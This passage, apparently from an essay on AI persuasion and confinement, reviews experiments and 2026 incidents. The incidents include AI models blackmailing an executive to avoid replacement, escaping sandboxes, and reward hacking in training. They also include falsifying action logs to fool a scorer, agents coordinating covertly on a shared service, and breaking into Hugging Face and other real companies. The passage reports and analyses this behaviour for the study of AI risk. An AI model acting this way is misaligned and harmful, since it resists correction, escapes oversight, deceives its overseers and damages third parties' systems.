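An AI that is better at changing people's minds is not necessarily better at getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (April 2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions, which people could then sign with their names and email addresses. Compared with a chat about something neutral, these conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected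 the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero in the first study and too weak to distinguish from zero in the second.

Changes of opinion came mostly from people who had not supported the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from existing supporters. If gatekeepers are similar, the firm sceptic whom Yudkowsky challenged may be less of a worry than an employee who already thinks the restrictions are excessive but has not yet acted on that view. Petitions are weak evidence about gatekeepers, but a developer can consider this possibility when deciding who may loosen a restriction.

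In the last of the June 2026 experiments, people could also give away any part of a £1 bonus, and Claude Opus 4.6 got them to donate 14.7 pence more on average than professional canvassers did. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examines less honest kinds of influence. It defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The study tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, with questions about public policy, finance and health. The model was able to change both beliefs and behaviour, including decisions about small sums of money. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded, so the cottage firm could not find the letters most likely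 to work by counting manipulative phrases.

The ten-point shift of opinion in these experiments cannot be converted into a probability that a gatekeeper would release an AI, because the participants were free to do what the AI wanted. Signing a petition broke no promise, and the researchers had given them the pound. A gatekeeper, by contrast, has promised not to release the AI, may be fired for releasing it, and can stop to ask a colleague. The participants were also paid to take part, which made them more patient listeners than most employees reading their mail.

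Averages could also understate the danger, because an AI that writes to many people may need to persuade only the most persuadable of them. Human fraudsters already talk employees into breaking security rules without needing to convince most of the people they approach. The experiments do undermine the reassuring belief that a model must be worse at persuasion than a skilled human.

People may also let an agent exceed its limits when it makes no argument for doing so. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people were asked to approve an agent's actions, some of which went further than they should have. Depending on how the experimenters had set up the permissions, participants approved 40%, 46% or 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The highest figure comes from people who had written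 their own permission rules. They were asked only about actions that their rules had left open, so the figure isn't evidence that writing rules made them careless. These results suggest that a routine request can succeed where a plea for freedom might put the reader on guard.

### What models have done with company mail

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the models to persuade. In other tests, researchers gave models access to company email and a reason to object to something, then recorded what the models wrote.

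Fortune (2025) reported on a May 2025 test in which Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company. The model learned from emails that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to expose the affair unless the company kept it running. The following month, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers in similar situations, with an executive in the engineer's place. In the most publicized version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

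These figures come from a scenario that Anthropic built to test whether a model would ever resort to blackmail. The scenario gave the model a damaging secret about an executive and few gentler ways to avoid being replaced. In a separate run, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the cases where it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it stated that it was probably in a test. This suggests that tests that look artificial may underestimate the behaviour. Because the executive was fictional, the test could not show whether the threats would have worked.

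In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmailed anyone on this evaluation. They also found that training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score without improving its behaviour in separate audits. A score of zero is therefore better evidence when the training did not resemble the test.

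Claude 3 Opus, an older model, used email more openly. In December 2024, Anthropic and Redwood Research published an experiment in which the model learned from a fictional scenario that its developer would train it to comply with harmful requests. In one variant, a supposed employee who shared its concerns offered it a chance to copy its own weights out of the company. *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* counts at least 15 cases in which the model instead tried to email Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to explain its objections. At least once, it also tried to copy other senior people there on the email. It did not always prefer email, however. The essay quotes another run in which the model considered having its weights taken out and thought about what it might do afterwards.

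The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a simulation in which a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.5, did something similar. Under the name Atlas, Claude was assisting a fictional safety team at Anthropic when it found conflicting results in the safety evaluation of a forthcoming model. It raised the matter with members of the team, then decided to email Amodei directly. Its instructions had included doing the right thing "even when it's hard".

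A letter to the chief executive leaves the decision with Anthropic, which self-exfiltration would not have done. The company can also learn something useful about the model from such a letter. But the letter is still an attempt to influence how the company trains or releases AI systems. If Amodei had changed the training because of it, the model would have had some indirect control over its own future. A company can welcome honest objections from a model and still want to decide whom the model writes to. Sometimes an email is only a report, as when Claude Mythos Preview wrote to a researcher during a 2026 test.

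### When people write back

An email account also lets people write to the AI, and it may not know which of them to obey. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied this with six agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own isolated cloud machine, a memory that lasted between conversations, an email account and access to a group chat. Twenty AI researchers wrote to the agents for two weeks, and many tried to make something go wrong.

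The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, as long as the requests did not look obviously harmful. An agent called Ash gave one of these people a list of 124 emails. Ash also agreed to keep a secret for someone who was not its owner, and later disabled its own mail program to protect the secret. It then reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's server. Another agent disclosed its owner's social security number, bank account number and medical details, all of which the researchers had invented. The agents refused some requests, including one to help forge emails.

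Shapira and colleagues looked for failures without measuring how often they occur, so these cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate. But they show that an agent can be influenced by the people it corresponds with, as well as influence them. Even if confinement stops an agent from pursuing its own aims, the agent can still pass on data or run a command because a stranger asked. Blocking unintended inward channels, as Babcock and colleagues required, would not prevent this, because an agent that answers customers has to receive their messages, which makes that channel an intended one.

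The same study offers little evidence that an agent would work patiently towards escape. The agents had two ways to act on a schedule without prompting, but they rarely used either to pursue a goal and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. Faults in the scheduling software may explain part of this, but the researchers did not see more initiative after fixing it. The agents dated from early 2026, and more capable ones may need less prompting.

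### When one agent writes both the code and the letters

An agent that writes software usually also corresponds with the people who decide whether to accept its code. It explains its changes, answers questions and replies to criticism, all of which can affect how closely a reviewer reads the code. The clearest precedent is a human effort that took more than two years.

In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were slightly slow. He traced the delay to a backdoor (a hidden means of access) in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had been sending the project useful work since 2021. The maintainer, an unpaid volunteer who ran the project largely alone, had come to trust Jia Tan enough to share control of its releases, and two releases in early 2024 contained the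 backdoor. Freund found it before it had reached most of the servers it could have opened to attackers.

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, and there is no sign that an AI was involved. The attackers were trying to break into other people's computers, so this was not an escape from confinement. But it shows how a gatekeeper can fail without losing an argument. The maintainer came to trust a helpful contributor, as open-source projects normally do. None of the persuasion experiments tests this kind of trust, because their conversations lasted minutes and the participants received no useful work.

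An AI programmer does useful work every day, so it can earn a reviewer's trust without trying to. If most of its changes have been good, an engineer has reason to read the next one less carefully. To exploit this as Jia Tan did, however, an AI would have to keep the same hidden aim for years. That would be difficult for a model that starts each task with no memory of the last, particularly when its developer may replace it within months. Agents with lasting memory would find this easier because they can leave themselves notes, but their owners can read those notes.

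In February 2026 an agent tried to pressure Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a library that many scientists use to draw graphs in the programming language Python. Shambaugh had rejected the agent's proposed change to the library because the project wanted human contributors for that kind of task. The agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post that accused him by name of prejudice and of protecting his own position. It later posted an apology. An anonymous person afterwards claimed to have been running the agent, but denied telling it to write the attack.

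The agent submitted code and published posts using access its operator had given it, so it did not escape from anything. No public account suggests that its weights moved or that it gained access to matplotlib's systems. The operator's story is hard to check, so it is uncertain how much of the attack was the agent's own initiative. Either way, the agent's public writing put personal pressure on Shambaugh, who had refused its code. The project never accepted the change, and the post drew attention to the agent's behaviour. Shambaugh was in a strong position to refuse because the library did not depend on the agent's work. An engineer at a company where AI writes most of the code would find it harder to refuse all of it.

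## What happened when a model was told to escape?

In a test, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview faced a barrier, unlike the agent that wrote about Scott Shambaugh, and got past it because it had been instructed to. Anthropic made the test public in April 2026, and its *System Card* (2026), a long report on the model's abilities and behaviour, describes it in one paragraph. By then, Anthropic had decided against a general release, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and was offering it only to selected partners for defensive work.

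The test was part of an automated audit, in which one AI model plays the user and tries to draw bad behaviour out of another. Mythos Preview controlled a sandboxed computer that was supposed to reach only a few chosen online services. The simulated user told it to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher running the evaluation. The model escaped, gained broad access to the internet, and emailed the researcher, who was in a park and was not expecting the email.

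Without being asked, the model also posted details of its escape method on several hard-to-find but public websites. Anthropic took this as an effort to demonstrate success, and called it concerning.

The escape and the email were therefore part of the assignment, but the posts were not. The broad internet access is harder to classify, since the model needed some way to send its message but perhaps not such broad access. One news summary in the AI Incident Database says the model reached the internet "without authorisation", which describes the posts better than the escape. The posts were also potentially more harmful than the email. Anthropic could repair the sandbox afterwards, but it could not be sure that nobody had copied the pages.

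Of the four events that people call escape, this was unauthorised outside access, although the test's own user had ordered it. The weights were on a separate system, as usual, and Anthropic noted in a footnote that the model had not shown it could reach them or any of the company's internal systems or services. The other three terms therefore do not apply. But the user had not told the model to go after the weights, so the test is not evidence of how well Anthropic protects them.

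### The same behaviour in training

Mythos Preview also occasionally tried to escape during training, when no user had asked it to. A model in training attempts an enormous number of tasks, and the process strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score. Each attempt is called an *episode*. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand episodes, Claude Opus 4.6 summarised them and flagged anything worrying, and researchers reviewed the results. In about 0.05% of episodes, Mythos Preview tried to get around the restrictions on its network access. In about 0.01%, it succeeded and downloaded data that let it skip the work it was supposed to do. This was reward hacking, by the same method as in the sandbox test.

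These rates correspond to about 500 attempts and 100 successes in every million episodes, so roughly one attempt in five worked. Somebody who read 200 episodes chosen at random would have only about a one-in-ten chance of finding an attempt, and could reasonably conclude that the model respected its limits. An error rate of 0.01% would be excellent for many kinds of software, but a sandbox is different because the 100 escapes are not reversed by the model staying inside in the other 999,900 episodes.

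The success rate is also less exact than it looks. If the sample contained 300,000 episodes, for instance, 0.01% would be about 30 cases, and the reviewing model may have missed others. A broader kind of behaviour was more common. In about 0.2% of episodes, the model widened its own access within its working environment after something had blocked it, sometimes even when it had been told not to.

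In every case Anthropic observed, the model used its internet access only to complete the task, so the direct harm was small. The indirect harm could be larger, because an undetected shortcut can earn a good score, and training then makes the model more likely to take shortcuts. Anthropic checks its tasks for such loopholes before training, but it acknowledged in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that these checks had missed some faulty tasks, and cited the behaviour in training as evidence.

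### A sandbox that held

External testers, whom Anthropic did not name, gave an early version of Mythos Preview several kinds of security task, including attempts to escape a sandbox. The model was very good at escaping through known weaknesses and configuration mistakes. But in a harder test, it found no novel way out of a properly configured sandbox with current security patches.

This suggests that the model's escapes depended largely on poor maintenance, which a developer can fix. Anthropic says its sandboxes may sometimes be misconfigured in ways that a model this capable could exploit. It now has Mythos Preview search the sandboxes for weaknesses, and expects the model would be somewhat likely to fail if it tried to break out. That expectation depends on the model reporting the weaknesses it finds.

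The failed attempt is still one result, for one early version, under a limit on how much text the model could produce. Anthropic treats the outside results as a lower bound because the model's performance was still improving when it reached that limit. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) observed the same pattern. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. The sandbox test suggests it would not, at least for that model with that much computing effort, but a developer could rely on that result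 only by keeping every sandbox in equally good condition.

### Best aligned and riskiest

Alignment does not necessarily create safety, as Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* put it. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date "by a significant margin" on essentially every dimension it could measure, but thought it probably posed more alignment-related risk than any model it had released before.

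Anthropic explained how both could be true by comparing the model to a mountaineering guide. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice but may still put clients in greater danger, because people hire seasoned guides for harder climbs and follow them into more remote places.

A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, and it often works in ways that ordinary users find harder to follow. It is also more useful when left alone, which tempts people to watch it less closely. Anthropic's staff had given Mythos Preview more access than earlier models and checked on it less often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one, but a company gives it three times as many tasks and each lapse does twice the damage. The expected damage is then 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 3 times as high. Anthropic still rated the overall risk as very low, though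 higher than for previous models. It concluded that the risk will rise if a developer's models improve but its safeguards stay the same.

The comparison assumes that the model is the more careful guide. Anthropic's evidence is that behaviour related to deception fell by more than half compared with Claude Opus 4.6, and that the final version took destructive actions in only 0.3% of cases in a test built to tempt it into them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* collects the main objections to treating such scores as a measure of alignment. Yudkowsky compared the model to a brilliant candidate for imperial China's civil-service examinations, who would earn record marks for essays on Confucian ethics by predicting what the examiner wanted. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused Anthropic of training away the visible warning signs and then calling the result aligned.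 Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, replied that the company had been fairly open about how inadequate its methods would be for a superintelligence, but did not accept that present-day alignment is meaningless.

One of Anthropic's own measurements gives the critics some support. Researchers found signs in the model's internal activity that it was privately considering whether it was in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rates had already suggested that a model may behave better when it suspects a test. If the critics are right, the model is less careful than it appears and the risk is higher than Anthropic estimated, which weakens the claim that it is the "best aligned" model but not the claim that it is the "riskiest". Newer models also don't always score better. Anthropic later placed Claude Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview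 in tests of its behaviour.

### Why a 24-hour check missed the worst

Anthropic had tested the model for problems before its staff began using it widely. For the first time, it kept a new model out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while a small group ran about a dozen sets of tests. The group replayed a week of real coding requests, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. The model refused, even under pressure. The testers noticed it inventing steps it had not carried out, but they found no sign of consistent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. Wide internal use began on 24 February 2026.

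The most worrying behaviour emerged only then. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a particular evaluation, and it shut down all similar evaluations for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it published an internal user's material on a public website, though the user had not wanted it made public. In rare cases, early versions also tried to hide actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden.

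Anthropic later gave several reasons for the miss. The behaviour it was most concerned about arose in long working sessions, which are difficult for its automated auditor to imitate. Much of it was also rare, so testers would have needed many transcripts to find it. Because only a small group had access to the model, it wasn't exposed to the variety of situations that arise in ordinary use. And with only a day available, the testers concentrated on the most blatant failures.

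Tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something once in 10,000 sessions, testers who run 2,300 independent sessions have about a one-in-five chance of seeing it. They would need roughly 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance. These figures assume that the tests reproduce the conditions in which the behaviour occurs, and Anthropic's experience suggests that its tests often did not.

Anthropic thinks the check was still worth having and plans to repeat it, with rehearsals on earlier versions and more tests inside the tools its staff use. thezvi considered the decision to begin internal use potentially the most important one in the process, because a badly misaligned model could do fatal damage before any public release. A longer check would catch more of the rare behaviour, but it would still miss many of the situations that matter, because they arise only once a large number of people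 have given the model real work.

### Ability and inclination

In the sandbox test, the model was following instructions when it escaped and sent the email. The test shows that the model had the skill to do these things, which is useful to people who design sandboxes, but it provides little evidence of what the model would do if left to itself. The same is true of the simulated network attack, which AISI had explicitly directed the model to carry out.

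Tests of what models were inclined to do gave more reassuring results, with one exception. AISI gave several models, including Mythos Preview, opportunities to sabotage AI safety research without prompting them to do so, and found no case of sabotage. It then tested whether models would continue sabotage already begun in earlier work, and thought these results "warrant close attention". In similar outside tests that Anthropic reported, a later version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers had written the beginning of the sabotage themselves, so the figures don't measure how often a model would start it.

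The sceptical reading is harder to apply to the public posts, the training episodes and the incidents among Anthropic's staff, because nobody had asked for any of these. They are evidence that the model was inclined to act this way, though not that it wished to be free. Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to complete its users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal of its own. It adjusted the training and did not see the same severe misbehaviour in the final version, though that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. But better scores on one model did not show that the problem was solved, and Anthropic has judged some later incidents involving Claude models to be more serious than the behaviour in its earlier system cards.

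An AI can leave a sandbox without wanting freedom. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* frames the question for policymakers as what a very capable model will do with a difficult goal, some autonomy and "imperfectly enforced constraints". If the cottage firm's AI cannot finish the cancellation rule because its test machine blocks a download, the job alone gives it a reason to get around the block. The firm probably chose that AI partly because it does not give up easily.

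## What have AI systems done when no one asked them to get out?

On 8 May 2026 an AI agent in training at OpenAI got stuck in much the same way. Its task was to complete a spreadsheet using files stored online, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a solution, and eventually attacked an internal service that supplied agents with software packages. This was one of the few services it could reach, and it was trying to get online through it. The attempt failed, but within ten weeks other OpenAI agents had got online through the same service and broken into another company.

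### From a missing file to a break-in

On 12 May an agent in another training run needed a file it could not get. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in the package service asking for it. OpenAI intended most of its agents to work in isolation, but they shared this service. The next day other agents began finding such notes and leaving their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, partly by using what they had read in the notes. OpenAI says an internal team saw an agent using the service as a message board around the same time, and also saw agents going online without permission.

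On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Agents kept using the service so heavily that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI then took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, which also erased the messages. The people leading the response did not realise the message board had existed. Testing resumed on 7 July.

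The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that outside researchers had described in a paper on 11 May, according to the programmer Simon Willison's chronology. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. Agents were told to use only that flaw. They ran in sandboxes with no direct internet connection and had no permitted way to contact one another. Most of the agents that later caused trouble ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never planned to release.

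On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where others could find it. A few hours later, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages, and some had found a new way onto the internet. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face credentials already exposed on the web and shared them. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and outside investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

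Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI staff to agents that were attacking the company's own research systems. Staff found that these agents had stored credentials matching those stolen from Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July, about eight weeks after its employees had first seen agents online without permission.

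### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI let three outsiders examine its agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist. Their 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never found the board. Of 533 agents active on it while the attack was growing, over 90% joined in.

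These counts are probably close, since the investigators estimate they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Their account of why the agents behaved as they did is less certain. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, most of them too long for a person to read, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. About 5% of the agents involved had run on that model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no chance to question the research model behind nearly all the others.

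OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, which left out May, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators wrote that they had marked any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their remit did not include how training had produced the behaviour, so the only account of that is OpenAI's own.

In their reasoning, the text a model writes to itself while it works, many agents recognised that they were acting outside the rules. One noted this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few declined to take part. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, another vetoed the plan because it would manipulate a real person. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, apparently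 to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

### Claude and the open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations in six of these runs, which Anthropic counted as three incidents. All six were hacking exercises in environments provided by an outside firm, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open, so Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of its environment.

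Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The total includes runs in which Claude never met a real target, so this rate doesn't measure how often it would attack one it came across. The first search also missed some records. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident in them, from January 2026. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs because the company's web address matched the name of the exercise's fictional target. In every run, it eventually recognised that the company was real but continued the attack. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It obtained credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had also deleted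 records.

Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry. The registry's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had run it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies, which install new packages to check them. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to get into that company's database. Claude had not targeted the company or known it existed, and it gained access only because the company ran the package.

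Early in that run, Claude wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, and later assumed that the machines that installed the package were scripted parts of the exercise. It needed an account to register the package, and at one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number. Anthropic said that a human in its place would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise.

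An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic at first found this encouraging because this model, the newest of the three, had behaved best. But when researchers later replayed the run from the same stage, the model usually continued attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by chance. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

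### When the agents were allowed online

On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a case in which it had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of hacking exercises on simulated networks, with seven models. AISI stresses that no agent escaped the sandbox, but in ten runs agents used the connection to take 19 separate actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the counts are a poor basis for comparing the models.

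That agent tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. All the activity AISI found took place within four days, whereas Jia Tan spent more than two years earning a maintainer's trust before planting the XZ backdoor. Of the incidents disclosed that summer, this came closest to Vinge's prisoner, because the agent needed a person to accept its work and wrote to that person to persuade them. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

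An earlier case drew attention in March 2026. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba reported that an agent called ROME had connected to an outside computer during training and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. No one had prompted it to do either. The company's firewall flagged the activity, which staff at first took for an ordinary security problem.

### Would almost any goal lead here?

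Omohundro, who later worked with Tegmark on the plan for machine-checked proofs, predicted something like this in 2008. In *The Basic AI Drives*, he imagined a robot whose only goal was to play chess. He argued that, without special precautions, it would resist being switched off and would "try to break into other machines and make copies of itself". It would do this even without any wish for freedom, because it couldn't win games while switched off and more computing power would help it win more.

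Bostrom developed the idea into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, which holds that certain intermediate aims make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations. These aims include staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more capable and acquiring resources. A sufficiently capable agent is therefore likely to pursue them whatever its final goal.

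To apply this to a sandbox, suppose an agent cares only about its score, with success worth 1 and failure 0. Let *p* be its chance of success by permitted means, *q* its chance by forbidden means, and *c* the penalty it expects for breaking the rules. It does better by breaking them whenever *q* − *c* is greater than *p*. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2, it has no reason to leave. If the task is impossible by permitted means, *p* is 0, and even a one-in-a-hundred chance outside is worth taking unless the agent expects a penalty of at least 0.01. The calculation doesn't include the content of the task, which is why Omohundro could use chess as his example.

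Before July, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the named flaw. If they are right, some of the answers that OpenAI had counted as correct must have been obtained some other way. OpenAI also found that the more an agent reasoned, the more likely it was to join the message board.

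There is also some evidence of resource-seeking. Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour of recruitment. They found that 97 showed interest in how the scorer worked or in getting access to it, and 66 showed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure. An AI classified the agents and nobody checked its work closely, so the figures are rough. Still, dozens of agents seem to have sought servers and passwords, which are useful for many tasks, without a definite plan for using them. The Alibaba agent's cryptocurrency looks like a purer example, although nobody has shown that the agent had any plan for the proceeds.

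Self-preservation fits less well. None of the seven motives in that analysis was survival or freedom, and several agents agreed to experiments that could end their own runs because the results would help the others. Most of these volunteers had little working time left or thought they had already spoiled their chances of a good score. Surviving would have done little for their task, so Omohundro's reasoning does not predict that they would protect themselves. His chess robot always has more games to win, but an agent working on one task for a few days has little use for a copy of itself that outlives the task. That may be why the agents collected passwords but did not try to set themselves up permanently elsewhere. An AI with a longer-lasting goal might behave differently, and the incidents of 2026 offer little evidence about that.

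The agents also miscalculated, because attacking Hugging Face could not have improved their scores. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flags, which OpenAI's scorer would have accepted. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. Many of them therefore attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about this check, which OpenAI was not using.

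Training offers a more direct explanation than a general argument about goals. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common over one of the research model's training runs. Some attempts were rewarded. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received a high score. This is reward hacking, and each success made the model more likely to try again.

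Anthropic tested that explanation in an experiment described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating could earn a reward, then put it in simulations based partly on the OpenAI and AISI incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other people's systems. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic does not claim that cheating in training is the only cause, and a simulation may not reproduce what happens on a real network. Still, the experiment is better evidence about causes than the incidents are, because the researchers changed the training and could compare the model before and after.

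The two explanations are compatible. Omohundro and Bostrom say why leaving a sandbox can be useful for almost any task, and reward hacking shows how a model can learn to leave without working through their argument. If the behaviour comes mostly from training, developers can reduce it by fixing the training tasks. But a very capable planner might work out the reasons for itself, even if those tasks had no flaws.

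### A loss of control, a broken test or a badly set task?

Anthropic first described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On that reading, people had connected Claude to the internet by mistake and told it that everything it saw was simulated, so it behaved reasonably given what it had been told. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still gave this explanation in September, saying the cause "was not a model deciding to break out".

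By then Anthropic had largely given up this defence. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concludes that Claude's reasoning was biased towards believing in the simulation, and concedes that the company had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. To test for this bias, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence it had seen during its run, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly done so about 1% of the time during the run.

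The researchers also replayed the run with stronger signs that the internet was real, added just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added signs. It abandoned the original route only when the researchers inserted an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. The open connection explains how Claude got online, but these results make it hard to blame the connection for what Claude did there.

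The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish as worded rather than as meant. In a hacking exercise, a model is told to attack something, and neither Anthropic's prompts nor AISI's set clear limits on where the agents could go or whom they could involve. OpenAI's later tests lend this reading some support. During ExploitGym, a model could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when it ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's ordinary products.

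Some agents broke the explicit wording of their instructions. OpenAI's agents were told to use only the named flaw, and many of them wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds before they attacked it. Some of AISI's agents had a misleading prompt that made them think no permitted solution existed, but others misbehaved even though they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly. The effect of clear instructions also faded quickly. When Anthropic's researchers reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. If it took three more steps after the reminder, the figure fell to 40%.

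OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and evidence that losing control of an AI is now a real possibility. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to face the implications. Others distrusted OpenAI's motives. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, for its article *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI's first announcement was more public relations than apology. A company that sells powerful models does benefit when people hear how powerful they are, which is a reason to discount OpenAI's description of the incident. But Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently, and outside investigators had read the messages.

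Some of those messages support the "loss of control" reading better than the break-in does. One agent had stopped because it thought it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead, treating this as authorisation, which only a person could properly give. The messages also outlasted the agents that wrote them. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package service. OpenAI could stop any agent it knew about, but what that agent had left behind could still influence others.

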